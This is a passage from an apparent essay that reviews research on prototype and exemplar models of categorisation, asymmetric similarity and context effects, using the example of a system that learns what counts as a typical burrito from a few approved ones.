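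If typicality depends instead on the average distance to the members, every position from 2 to 8 is equally typical, because the average distance is always 3.5. If it depends only on the distance to the nearest member, the four members are equally typical and more typical than anything else. In *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Holmqvist compare rules like these for sorting things into categories. They note that the rules often sort things very similarly, which makes it hard to find out experimentally which one people use.

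Gärdenfors and Holmqvist propose that natural categories are convex, so that anything between two members is also a member. This follows if people assign each thing to the category with the nearest prototype and measure distance in a straight line. Convexity implies that a lukewarm burrito is a burrito if cold and hot ones are, which seems right. The lukewarm burrito can still be atypical, and the exemplar model allows for this because it can give a member of a category a low typicality score.

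### Small metal spoons and large wooden ones

The category of spoons has more than one cluster. Spoons for eating are mostly small and metal, while wooden spoons are mostly large and used for cooking. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, had 25 students rate how typical various spoons were, with higher numbers meaning more typical. Each student made only half of the comparisons, such as how typical a wooden spoon is of large spoons, or how typical a large spoon is of wooden spoons.

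| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

The students considered metal spoons more typical than wooden ones, and small spoons more typical than large ones. Yet a large wooden spoon came a close second in typicality. If people judged material and size separately, it would have come last, since it has the less typical value of both.

An exemplar model can produce this order. In an invented example, someone remembers eight small metal spoons, four large wooden ones and one large metal one, and each difference in size or material multiplies the similarity between two spoons by 0.1. The summed similarities are 8.14 for a small metal spoon, 4.18 for a large wooden one, 2.20 for a large metal one and 1.21 for a small wooden one, which is the same order as in the students' ratings. A prototype built from the most common size and material is a small metal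 spoon, and the large wooden spoon matches it on neither.

However, the students rated the four kinds of spoon as examples of narrower categories such as "large spoon", not simply as spoons. Medin and Shoben designed the study to test the modification model, Osherson and Smith's theory of how people combine adjectives with nouns. According to that model, the word "large" changes only the size part of the prototype for "spoon", so metal should remain the more typical material. The ratings contradicted this kind of prediction for 19 of the 20 nouns in the study.

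This counts against a prototype that treats each property separately. It does not rule out a richer one that records which properties go together, or two prototypes, one for eating and one for cooking. Medin and Shoben doubt that people store all such correlations in advance, because there are too many. A bird's size, for example, goes with its colour, song, feet and eggs. They think it more likely that people work out a correlation when they need it, by recalling examples. *The role of instance retrieval in understanding complex concepts* later used this idea to explain the spoon ratings, proposing that people judge a large spoon by the large spoons they remember.

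### Patterns that nobody had seen

The early experimental evidence seemed to favour prototypes. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made patterns of dots, distorted each one in several ways, and taught people to sort the distorted versions without showing them the originals. In experiments like this, according to Medin and Schaffer, people classify the unseen originals almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they practised on, and better than other new patterns. Over several days, they also forget the practised patterns more than the originals. It looks as if people had worked out the average and stored it.

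An exemplar model explains both results without a stored average. The original usually has the most close neighbours among the distorted versions, so its summed similarity is high even though nobody has seen it. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, which makes everything in memory seem more alike. In the six-shape example, suppose each difference multiplies similarity by 0.1 at first and by 0.4 after a delay. Predicted accuracy then falls from about 90% to below 67% on the practised shape 0011, and from about 90% to 69% on the new shape 1000. The practised shape loses more accuracy because its main advantage was an exact match in memory.

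Nosofsky reanalysed several such experiments. In one, by Omohundro, people learned three categories of dot patterns with 4, 8 and 12 members, then tried to pick out which of three patterns they had seen before. The two wrong answers were equally far from the correct pattern, but one of them was nearer to the category's prototype. A week after learning the largest category, people chose the correct pattern 43% of the time, the wrong pattern nearer the prototype 39% of the time and the other wrong pattern 18% of the time. Nosofsky's exemplar model predicted 45%, 38% and 16%.

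The model fit an experiment by Metcalfe and Fisher less well. It correctly ranked the unseen prototypes as the most familiar patterns, but people claimed to recognise them 73% of the time and the model predicted only 66%. Nosofsky suggests that noise in people's memories might explain the gap, since a blurred memory of any member could still resemble the prototype.

Another experiment he reanalysed shows that the most central instance need not be the most familiar. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth taught people to sort descriptions of individuals, each giving an age, education and marital status, into two clubs. Participants were most confident when assigning the prototypical member to a club, although they had never read its description, but they were most confident of having seen descriptions that had come up often. Nosofsky's model closely reproduced both confidence rankings with a single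 adjustable parameter. Someone who calls a burrito "ordinary" might mean either that it is clearly a burrito or that they have seen many like it, and an exemplar model calculates these with different sums.

### More typical but less certain

Nosofsky also tested his account of typicality directly, with data from an experiment by Lyle Bourne. The participants learned a category of geometric figures that depended on two features, say, red and square. A figure with exactly one of the features always belonged to the category, and a figure with neither never did. Red squares belonged to it with a probability that varied between groups of participants.

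In the group where red squares belonged to the category 75% of the time, people judged the red square more typical than figures that had just one of the features, even though they were less sure that it belonged. They chose it as the better example in 71% of these comparisons, but classified it as a member only about 80% of the time, while they classified the other figures as members nearly always.

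In Nosofsky's model, typicality depends only on similarity to the category's members, and the red square shares a feature with all of them. Classification also depends on the non-members, some of which were red squares. The typicality formula explained 96.1% of the variation in people's preferences, although a strict statistical test rejected it.

A conservative concept based on this kind of typicality score would not use the negative examples. It could admit something that closely resembles many approved burritos even if it is identical to one the user rejected. A system can avoid this by combining typicality with a separate test of membership.

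### Nine shapes and a long dispute

Most models predict that people will do well on prototypes, so Medin and Schaffer devised two categories in which an item's closeness to the prototype can conflict with its closeness to other members. Psychologists now call these categories the 5-4 structure because one has five members and the other has four.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
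| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

The prototype of A is 1111, which is not among the nine items. 1110 differs from it in one place and 1010 differs in two, so 1110 should be easier to learn if people compare items with prototypes. But 1110 has only one close neighbour (an item that differs in one place) in A, 1010, and two in B, 1100 and 0110. 1010 has two close neighbours in A and none in B. If each differing place multiplies similarity by 0.2, the context model predicts that people will put 1010 in the correct category about 92% of the time and 1110 about 76% of the time.

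When 32 people learned these categories with coloured geometric shapes, they made an average of 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010. With simple drawings of faces, the averages were 5.5 and 4.2, a difference that was statistically reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task. All 14 also classified 1010 faster than 1110. These results favour the exemplar model, but the evidence as a whole is less decisive than the learning errors alone, because both kinds of model predicted the pattern of people's classifications in tests after the training about equally well.

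Many later studies used the same nine items, but the psychologists John Paul Minda and David Smith came to doubt what those studies showed. In 1998 they had found that prototype models did better early in learning when the categories were larger and more distinct. Small categories that overlap as much as those in the nine-item set might encourage people to memorise each item. In 2002 they reported that a prototype model fitted individual learners' results on the 5-4 structure better than a comparable exemplar model did. They argued that even when learners did better on 1010, the exemplar model could explain this only by assuming an implausible distribution of attention.

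Nosofsky and Safa Zaki objected that comparisons of this kind confuse what people remember with how consistently they respond. Someone whose memories favour category A by 61% to 39% might choose A 61% of the time, or might choose it nearly always. An exemplar model can represent the more consistent person by raising each category's sum to a power before comparing the sums. A power of 5 turns the 61% in the earlier example into 90%. A prototype model doesn't need this extra step, because increasing c has the same effect. In 2003, Zaki, Nosofsky and colleagues reanalysed Minda and Smith's data with equally flexible models, and the exemplar model fitted better.

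The exemplar model has the stronger case on this category structure, but few everyday categories have five members that overlap so much with four non-members. The psychologist Douglas Hintzman, who developed an exemplar-only model of memory, preferred laboratory categories because an experimenter can control how often and how recently people see each example, and how similar the examples are. For natural categories, these things are usually unknown. People also learn about natural categories from what others tell them, which the experiments leave out.

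Wouter Voorspoels, Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms addressed part of this gap in 2008 by fitting both kinds of model to typicality ratings for everyday categories. They built the two models from the same equations, so the models differed mainly in whether they compared an item with the category's average or with its members. The exemplar model better predicted both the group's average ratings and individual participants' ratings. This study is more relevant to burritos than the 5-4 structure is, because participants had learned the categories in ordinary life and were judging typicality. The stored "exemplars" were kinds of thing, such as robins, rather than particular birds, so the study doesn't show that people remember every robin or burrito they have come across.

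### Between one summary and every member

A model can also store several summaries. In the psychologist John Anderson's rational model, people group similar examples into clusters and compare new things with the clusters. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that this model generalises Medin and Schaffer's context model. The rational model reduces to the context model when each cluster contains a single exemplar. Another clustering model, SUSTAIN, begins with one cluster and adds another after a surprising example, such as one it has just put in the wrong category.

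For the members at 1, 2, 8 and 9, again with c = 1, the most typical position depends on the number of clusters.

| What the model stores | Most typical position |
|---|---|
| One cluster, at 5 | 5 |
| Two clusters, at 1.5 and 8.5 | 1.5 and 8.5 |
| Four separate members | 2 and 8 |

A model with two clusters seems closest to what a sensible person would say about this category, that it has two sorts of member, each with its own typical case. It also avoids a drawback of the exponential exemplar model, in which the highest score on a line always falls exactly on a stored member. A system that used the exemplar model to choose a burrito might just copy one it had already seen.

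### Which categories make the models disagree

Prototype and exemplar models give the same results for categories whose members cluster around a single centre. If the members lie at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, both models select 5 when c = 1. Their results differ when the members form separate groups, as hot and cold burritos do, or when properties are correlated, as size and material are in spoons. The average of such a category may not match any real member.

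The value of c matters as well. In the 5-4 structure, the never-shown prototype 1111 differs in one place from four members of A and in two places from the fifth. If each difference multiplies similarity by s, the prototype's summed similarity is 4s + s², while that of 1010 is 1 + 2s + 2s³. The prototype scores higher than every member of A only when s is greater than 0.5. When s is smaller, 1010 scores higher than the prototype because it matches itself exactly. Exemplar theory therefore does not determine whether the typical burrito is an average or a copy of a remembered one without an estimate of c, which sets how fast similarity falls as differences increase.

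This is hardest with very few examples, as in the burrito problem. Five approved burritos might come from one group or from two, and a system cannot easily tell which. If three are small and contain egg, and two are large and contain beef, the user may want one of those two kinds, or may not care how size and filling go together. The prototype and exemplar models would give very different rankings to a medium burrito with half of each filling, and both would be consistent with all five examples.

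## Asymmetric similarity

Prototype and exemplar models usually rely on distance, which is the same in both directions, but people's similarity judgments can depend on which item is compared to which. For example, it sounds natural to say that an ellipse is like a circle, but odd to say that a circle is like an ellipse. Tversky concluded from such asymmetries that psychologists should not treat similarity as a symmetric relation.

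His conclusion seems to rule out a metric that reproduces people's sense of what an ordinary burrito is, but that depends on what causes the asymmetries and on whether people rating typicality ever compare the same two things in both directions.

### North Korea and China

A statement of the form "a is like b" has a subject, a, and a referent, b, to which we compare it. We say that a son resembles his father and that a portrait resembles the sitter, rather than the reverse. Tversky's explanation is that we tend to choose the more prominent thing as the referent. To test this, he and Itamar Gati drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one seemed more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg.

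The participants were two groups of 69 Israeli college students. The first group picked the more prominent country in each pair, and a large majority agreed with the experimenters' choice for every pair but one. The second group chose between "country a is similar to country b" and the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most of them preferred the sentence that put the more prominent country second, as the referent. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only three preferred "Red China is similar to North Korea".

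Tversky also tested whether the degree of similarity itself changes with direction, since speakers might prefer one word order only because it is more helpful to describe an obscure country by reference to a famous one. Two groups of 77 students rated similarity on a 20-point scale. One group rated, for instance, how similar the USSR is to Poland, and the other rated how similar Poland is to the USSR. The average rating was significantly higher when the more prominent country was the referent. When two smaller groups rated how different the countries were, the average rating was lower when the more prominent country was the referent, as one would expect.

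Tversky doesn't report the averages for these ratings, but his significance tests allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. He computed an asymmetry score for each of the 154 students by subtracting their average rating for pairs with a prominent subject from their average for pairs with a prominent referent. The t statistic was 2.99, so the mean score was 2.99 / √154, or about 0.24 standard deviations above zero. Each student rated a given pair in only one direction, so differences between pairs add noise to the scores. Even so, the asymmetry is far less consistent in the ratings than in the choice between phrases, which was nearly unanimous.

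The same pattern appeared with 16 pairs of geometric figures. In half of the pairs, one figure had better form, meaning it was more regular or well shaped. In the rest, the figures had about equally good form but one was more complex. Students preferred the better or more complex figure as the referent in every pair, and two groups of 67 gave higher similarity ratings when that figure was the referent. Salience, or how prominent an object is, can't simply be the number of parts it has, because a figure with good form may be simpler than the other figure in its pair and still be more salient.

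### Flashed letters and Morse code

The more alike two things are, the more often people confuse them, so people's mistakes can be used to measure similarity without depending on how they understand the word "similar". Confusions are often asymmetric too. Psychologists usually explained this by response bias, a tendency to favour some answers over others. Someone who favours the answer "E" will call an F an E more often than they call an E an F, even if F is as similar to E as E is to F.

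Tversky and Yoav Cohen avoided this problem with a task in which nobody had to name a letter. They briefly showed 32 people two block letters, one after the other, and asked whether the two were identical. In each block of ten trials, one letter was the standard, which the participants knew in advance, and the other varied. Tversky assumed that people compare the varying letter with the standard, so that the standard acts as the referent. He also assumed that a letter is more prominent than any letter it contains (E, for example, contains F).

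For the 19 pairs in which one letter contained the other, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard was the larger letter and 12.4% when it was the smaller one. This difference was highly significant, and a preference for naming certain letters can't explain it.

The largest set of confusions came from an experiment Ernst Rothkopf published in 1957. He played pairs of Morse code signals, drawn from a set of 36, to 598 people and asked whether the two signals were the same. Each person judged about a quarter of all the ordered pairs. Tversky compared how often people confused a short signal followed by a longer one with how often they confused the same two signals in the opposite order. He did the same with data Myron Wish collected in 1967 using signals made of three tones and two silences.

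| Pairs of signals | Number of pairs | More confusions with the shorter signal first | More confusions with the longer signal first | No difference | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothkopf, all that differ in length | 555 | 336 | 181 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Rothkopf, one contained in the other | 195 | 128 | 55 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Wish, all that differ in length | 386 | 241 | 117 | 28 | 5.9 |

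These data leave little doubt that order matters. They support Tversky's explanation less directly than the letters do, because neither signal was a standard, so he had no independent way to tell which one people treated as the subject. He assumed that longer signals are more prominent and inferred from the results that people compare the first signal with the second. If the asymmetry had been reversed, he could have inferred that they compare the second with the first.

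### 103 is virtually 100

Rosch connected asymmetry with typicality in *Cognitive Reference Points*, another paper from 1975. She proposed that people use prototypes as fixed points for judging other things, and tested the idea with colours, the angles of lines, and numbers. The prototypes included pure red, multiples of 10, and vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines. An off-red was a variant.

According to Tversky's account of the study, participants filled in the blanks of sentences such as "___ is virtually ___". They generally put the prototype second, so they preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In another task, Rosch fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place a second item to show how far apart the two felt. In all three domains, they placed a variant closer to a fixed prototype than they placed the prototype to a fixed variant,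 even though physical distance on the board is symmetric.

Rosch attributed the asymmetry to the special role of prototypes. Tversky attributed it to salience, and prototypes are usually more salient than their variants. His account also predicts an asymmetry between two poor examples of a category, such as a slightly distorted square and a badly distorted one. He adds that the two explanations are nearly the same if being a prototype is a matter of degree.

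Asymmetry also appears when people respond to a prompt. Asked for a word associated with "leopard", people say "tiger" more often than they say "leopard" when given "tiger". The psychologist Wendell Garner gave people a dot pattern and asked them to choose a similar but not identical one. They usually chose a well-formed pattern in response to a poorly formed one, and not the reverse. "Tiger" may just come to mind more easily because it is a more common word, but that explanation works less well for Garner's task because people chose from a set in front of them. If burritos are like dot patterns, a person asked for something similar to a slightly odd burrito would tend to choose a more standard one.

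### How the contrast model produces asymmetry

Tversky's theory represents an object as a set of features. Similarity increases with the features that two objects share and decreases with the features that only one of them has. For example, we can treat the straight lines in block letters as features. The letter E is more similar to F than to I, because E and F share more lines. The letter I is more similar to F than to E, because F has fewer lines that are missing from I.

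These requirements allow many different formulas. Tversky adds the assumption that the three sets of features (shared, only in a, and only in b) contribute independently. If one combination of shared features and features of a makes for greater similarity than another, for example, it does so whatever features b alone has. Together with two more technical assumptions, this leads to the contrast model:

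S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B is the set of features that a and b share, A − B is the set that only a has, and B − A is the set that only b has. The function f measures the salience of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task.

The model's asymmetry comes from the weights α and β. Tversky's focusing hypothesis is that people judging how similar a is to b focus on a, the subject, so its distinctive features count for more than b's and α is greater than β. When people judge how similar a and b are to each other, neither is the subject, so the weights should be equal and the asymmetry should disappear.

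Suppose that a variant and a prototype share five features, that one further feature belongs only to the variant, and that four belong only to the prototype. Each feature has a salience of 1, and the weights are θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of the variant to the prototype is

5 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.4,

and the similarity of the prototype to the variant is

5 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

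The shared features add 5 to the similarity in both directions. The prototype's four extra features lower it by 0.8 when the prototype is the referent and by 3.2 when the prototype is the subject. In general, when α is greater than β, the less salient object is more similar to the more salient one than the reverse.

Another of Tversky's studies suggests that the features people list for objects can predict similarity ratings. He had 48 students rate the similarity of every pair of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and an elevator, and 40 others list the vehicles' features. A contrast model that counted shared and unshared features correlated with the ratings at .72. When he took into account how many students mentioned each feature, the correlation rose to .87. This version gave the unshared features of both vehicles the same weight, so the result supports feature matching but doesn't test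 the explanation of asymmetry.

### A separate number for each item

The main reply from defenders of distance is that an asymmetric judgment may combine a symmetric similarity with something that belongs to each item separately. The contrast model itself has this form if features are additive, meaning that the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its features. Rearranging the formula gives

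S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − ½(α + β)[f(A − B) + f(B − A)] + ½(α − β)[f(B) − f(A)].

Swapping a and b changes the sign of the last term and leaves the other terms the same. The last term depends only on the difference in overall salience. In the example, the symmetric part is 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The prototype has nine features and the variant has six, so the last term has magnitude 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The two similarities are therefore 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4 and 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6.

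The symmetric part can be turned into a distance. Tversky cites a proof by Sattath that, with additive features, any symmetric version of the contrast model can be rewritten, using suitable new feature weights, as a constant minus the total weight of the features that only one of the two objects has. That total satisfies the metric axioms, so a person whose judgments followed the contrast model exactly could be using a metric with a correction for salience.

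The psychologist Eric Holman had described a more general model of this kind in 1979, and Nosofsky used it in 1991 to argue that asymmetries often reflect properties of individual items. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives the formula as

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)],

where p(i, j) is the observed similarity of i to j, s is a symmetric similarity, and F is any increasing function. The numbers r(i) and c(j) are item biases, one for i as the first item and one for j as the second. In the contrast model, r(i) is the salience of i multiplied by −½(α − β), and c(j) is the salience of j multiplied by ½(α − β).

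Item bias is broader than the response bias that Tversky's letter task excluded. It covers anything about a single item, including its salience, that raises or lowers judgments regardless of what people compare it with. Payment can have a similar effect. Johannesson reanalysed part of an experiment in which people identified sounds by loudness and the payment encouraged them to underestimate it. A symmetric model's average error was about 70 times that of a model with one bias number for each sound, although that model also fitted poorly. This result is not evidence that a loud sound is more similar to a soft one than the soft one is to the loud one.

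Johannesson's own model adds only one number for each item, its prominence. It multiplies the symmetric similarity of two items by the prominence of the second divided by that of the first. He asked six people to rate the 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. A symmetric model, which uses 36 similarity values for these pairs, had an average error of .154 on his measure. Adding the nine prominences reduced the error to .043. The same kind of correction reduced the error for Rothkopf's Morse signals from .174 to .053.

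A model with more parameters will nearly always fit the data better, so predicting missing ratings is a fairer test than fit. When Johannesson left out some of each person's ratings of the countries, his model matched or beat the symmetric model's best result only if about 15 or fewer of the 72 ratings were missing. Estimating both similarities and prominences requires a lot of data from each person, more than a user provides by approving five burritos.

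The prominences are also hard to predict from first principles. In another study, Johannesson had eight people rate nine colours that ran from magenta through pure red to orange. He did not find that prominence peaked at pure red and fell on either side, as it should have if it depended mainly on being a good example of a colour. His sample is small, but the result doesn't fit easily with Rosch's view that pure red should be a reference point.

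An item bias model also predicts that the directions of asymmetries are transitive. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be more similar to c than c is to a. This is because a single number for each item, c minus r in Holman's notation, determines the direction in every pair. Judgments could break this rule if people considered different features when the comparison was reversed. In Tversky's example from metaphor, "a man is like a tree" implies that the man has roots, while "a tree is like a man" implies that the tree has a life history. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky also described asymmetries that item bias can't explain.

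### Crowded regions of the space

The psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed another way to keep a geometric model in 1978. In her distance-density model, two items seem less similar if they lie in crowded parts of the space, perhaps because people make finer distinctions where there are many similar things. One version of the formula is

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + a D(x) + b D(y),

where d is an ordinary distance and D(x) measures how many other items lie near x. If people focus on x, then a is greater than b, and an item in a crowded region seems further from an isolated one than the isolated one does from it. The model also allows some items to seem more similar to themselves than others do, which violates minimality.

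Density is a kind of item bias, but unlike salience, it would create a problem for conservative concepts. If the density hypothesis were true, approving a hundred more bean burritos would make each of them seem less similar to everything else. The distance between two burritos would then depend on how many others the system had stored.

Krumhansl found support for her density model in Rothkopf's Morse data. Signals in the middle of the space, where others surround them, were harder to confuse than equally distant signals near the edge, and pairs with large asymmetries also differed in density. But Tversky had already attributed the asymmetries in the same data to the length of the signals. In other data sets, density correlated with the number of features that items share (.77 for digits and .62 for letters). For letters, a reanalysis by Appelman and Mayzner also found asymmetries in the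 opposite direction from what her model predicts.

*Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* (Corter, 1987) reports six experiments that changed density while keeping the items themselves the same, to separate its effect from other factors. In one experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of 12 ellipses, nine of which were the same for everyone. For about half the students, the other three were nearly identical to one of the shared ellipses, and for the rest they were nearly identical to a different one. If higher density reduces similarity, students who saw an ellipse with its three near-copies should have rated it less similar to the other eight shared ellipses than students who saw it without them.

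Corter found no significant effect of density with ellipses, drawings of faces or letter-like figures, and all three small differences were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. He also briefly showed people pairs of the letter-like figures, and in another experiment pairs of real letters, and asked whether the two were the same. Density had no reliable effect on their mistakes there either.

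An effect appeared only when people had to identify a single letter. Adding F and P to a set that contained E made people less likely to answer "E" when they had seen one of the other letters. Corter attributes this to how people choose an answer, because some of their mistaken answers go to F and P instead of E. The crowding around the letter people saw made no difference. The effect on answers is uncertain, since only 24 people took part and the result was only just significant in a one-sided test.

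Corter did not measure asymmetries directly, but if density doesn't change how similar two things seem, it can't make them seem more similar in one direction than in the other. His students had only a few minutes to become familiar with the added items, so years of experience with many similar things might have a different effect. A designer has no reason from these experiments to expect that storing more bean burritos will change how similar they seem to people.

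### Attempts to repeat the country study

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend Tversky's work on ratings and were surprised to find almost no asymmetry. They began with 12 pairs of countries, five of them from his list, and 12 pairs of animals. Forty people largely agreed about which country was bigger or more populous and which animal was bigger or more ferocious. Another 84 people rated the similarity of the pairs from 1 to 9, some in one direction and some in the other. Some rated the countries and animals in separate blocks, while others rated them mixed with unrelated pairs such as toys and tools.

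After two more studies, they tried a stronger manipulation. They took 12 pairs on which people had agreed about prominence and asked each participant to rate both directions, one immediately after the other.

| Pairs rated | Average with the prominent item as referent | Average with the prominent item as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, in a separate block | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Animals, mixed with other pairs | 4.56 | 4.49 |
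| Countries, in a separate block | 5.48 | 5.39 |
| Countries, mixed with other pairs | 5.48 | 5.52 |
| 12 selected pairs, both directions | 4.22 | 3.97 |

Only the last difference was statistically reliable. It was a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale and appeared in nine of the 12 pairs. Asking people for both directions in succession may encourage them to give different answers, but it doesn't indicate which answer should be higher, so the result supports Tversky's prediction. Tversky's own ratings showed the asymmetry in 15 of 21 pairs, according to Aguilar and Medin.

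In one of the intermediate studies, 261 students rated the similarity or difference of 30 varied pairs, such as a zebra and a skunk or a brain and a computer. Tversky and Gati had found that the country people called more prominent was almost always the one they preferred as the referent. In this study, prominence and referent preference were only weakly related, and neither predicted the differences between ratings in the two directions. Salience may therefore be several properties that happen to coincide for countries.

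Direction did affect what people thought about. When some of these students listed the features that came to mind during the similarity ratings, they listed, for each pair, an average of 57.1 features that belonged only to the subject and 51.1 that belonged only to the referent. The focusing hypothesis predicts this difference, but the ratings didn't differ by direction. Aguilar and Medin consider the possibility that people choose different shared features in each direction, which could make the ratings equally high. For example, people might compare North Korea with China as communist countries, but compare China with North Korea as countries hostile to the United States. But this doesn't explain why the asymmetry also failed to appear when the question named the feature, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"

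In 1996, Richard Catrambone and two colleagues reported small but reliable asymmetries when people compared unfamiliar countries with familiar ones. Aguilar and Medin repeated that experiment with the same countries and procedure. The averages differed in the expected direction by less than a tenth of a point, and the difference wasn't reliable even when they combined two versions of the experiment, which gave them twice as many participants as the original.

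People have strong preferences about word order, at least for countries, and they confuse Morse signals more in one order than in the other, but asymmetries in rated similarity are small and often fail to appear. Typicality data consist mostly of ratings, so a symmetric measure would probably lose little by ignoring asymmetry. Tversky accepts symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts, though not as a universal principle.

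### From the instance to the category

Someone who rates a burrito's typicality compares that burrito with the category. The candidate is always the subject of the comparison, and the prototype or the remembered burritos are always the referent. Nosofsky's exemplar model has this form, and so does Rosch's rating task, in which people rate how good an example of a bird a robin is, not the reverse.

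The direction still affects which ratings a designer should collect. Consider the variant from the earlier example as a candidate burrito. It shares five of the prototype's nine features and has one of its own. A second candidate shares seven and has four of its own. Its similarity to the prototype is

7 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.4,

exactly the same as the first candidate's. But if someone asks how similar each candidate and the prototype are to each other, with equal weights of 0.5, the second candidate scores 4.0 and the first 2.5. A metric fitted to answers to that question would be too generous to burritos with many features of their own.

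Contamination is one such feature. If people follow the focusing hypothesis, a toxin they know about lowers similarity by 0.8 times its salience when they compare the poisoned burrito with an approved one, but by only 0.2 times its salience when they compare the approved burrito with the poisoned one. The natural direction of a typicality judgment is therefore also the more cautious one, at least for unwanted additions.

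A metric fitted to ratings in that direction can place both candidates at the same distance from the prototype. It would then fit the reverse comparisons poorly, because the first candidate scores 1.6 in them and the second 4.6. A system might need to fit both directions if it used the same function to compare approved burritos with one another, since each burrito would be the subject in some comparisons and the referent in others. A typicality rating requires only comparing an instance with its category, so asymmetry alone doesn't prevent a metric from reproducing it.

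## How context changes similarity and typicality

Context is harder to deal with than asymmetry. A person may answer the same question about the same two things differently depending on what else is on the page or what scene an earlier sentence has set.

### Austria, Sweden and Hungary

Tversky thought that a feature's salience depends on its intensity and its diagnostic value. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the size of a letter, stays much the same across settings. Diagnostic value is how useful the feature is for sorting the things under consideration. "Real" has no diagnostic value among actual animals, since all of them are real, but it becomes useful once the set includes a centaur and a mermaid. According to his diagnosticity principle, the features people use to sort a set into groups gain weight, so things in the same group come to seem more alike.

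To test this, he asked 35 students whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most similar to Austria. Another 35 answered the same question with Norway in place of Poland.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose the third option | Chose Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| Norway | 14% | 26% | 60% |

The swap reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary and changed how people grouped the countries. When separate groups of students divided the four countries into two pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden if the set included Poland, and 96% put Austria with Hungary if it included Norway. Medin and colleagues suggest that including Poland made politics the natural basis for grouping, because Poland and Hungary were communist at the time and Austria and Sweden were not, and that including Norway made geography more natural.

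Austria is an unusually strong example. The shares differed by 35 points for Sweden and 24 for Hungary, but the average difference over all 20 pairs of sets was 9 points. Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* describes another version, in which students ranked the three countries instead of choosing one. The average effect was 11 points, but for the Austria set, the shares of students who ranked Sweden and Hungary first changed by only 3 and 15 points, respectively.

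Simple drawings of faces produced a larger effect. Tversky asked two groups of 50 people which of three faces was most similar to a neutral one. When the options were one frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% chose the frowning face. When a second frowning face replaced one of the smiling faces, only 12% chose the original frowning face, and 80% chose the remaining smiling one.

### Neighbours on one continent or two

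The diagnosticity principle also predicts that two things will seem more alike when the set they belong to becomes more varied, which Tversky calls the extension effect. Lennart Sjöberg had found something similar with musical instruments. When a clarinet was added to a set of string instruments, people rated the string instruments as more similar to each other. But people tend to give the same average rating to any list of comparisons, so if they rate the clarinet pairs low, they may rate the other pairs higher just to keep the average steady.

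Tversky and Gati avoided this problem by using only pairs of neighbouring countries on the same continent, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Some students rated eight European pairs or eight American pairs, and others rated four of each. Being European distinguishes some countries from others only in the mixed lists. Students rated the same pairs as more similar in those lists, by an average of 0.57 points on a 20-point scale.

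The evidence for this effect is weak. The t statistic of 2.11 over 16 pairs reaches the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. Nearly all of the increase came from the American pairs, whose similarity rose by an average of 1.0, compared with 0.14 for the European pairs. The similarity of Sweden and Norway fell from 17.1 to 15.0.

### Does Norway take choices from Sweden?

The country choices may have a simpler explanation. Some people may think Austria is most like a Scandinavian country. When Norway is available, these people split their choices between Norway and Sweden, so Sweden's share falls even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. Medin and two co-authors raised this objection in 1995. The same substitution effect occurs in consumer choice, where chocolate ice cream takes customers away from vanilla.

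Substitution could explain most of the Austria result. In the extreme case, everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary. Sweden would then get 49% against Hungary in the Poland group and 40% (14 + 26) in the Norway group. The remaining nine-point gap is about three students in a group of 35, which could easily be chance. For the faces, the same correction leaves the frowning side with 44% in one group and 20% in the other, so substitution can't easily explain that result.

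Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, ran four preregistered replications. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original studies, and then ranked all three. With rankings, substitution can be removed by checking only whether someone placed Sweden above Hungary, wherever they placed Norway. Tversky and Gati's ranking version did not remove it, because they counted only the country in first place.

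The choices followed the original pattern, though more weakly, with an average effect of 4.75 points. The rankings gave these results, where a positive number means a change in the direction Tversky predicted:

| Study | Participants | Effect on rankings (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −2.9 |
| Faces, American online workers | 202 | 17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | −1.2 |
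| Countries, American online workers | 201 | 1.2 |

When Evers and Lakens combined the four studies, the effect on choices was 0.23 standard deviations and statistically reliable. The effect on rankings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25, so they found no clear evidence of an effect once they excluded substitution.

Swapping countries changed how people grouped them, even though it didn't reliably reorder them by similarity. Separate participants sorted the same sets, and nearly every swap moved the target country towards the expected partner. For example, replacing Poland with Norway changed Austria's partner for about half of the Dutch students.

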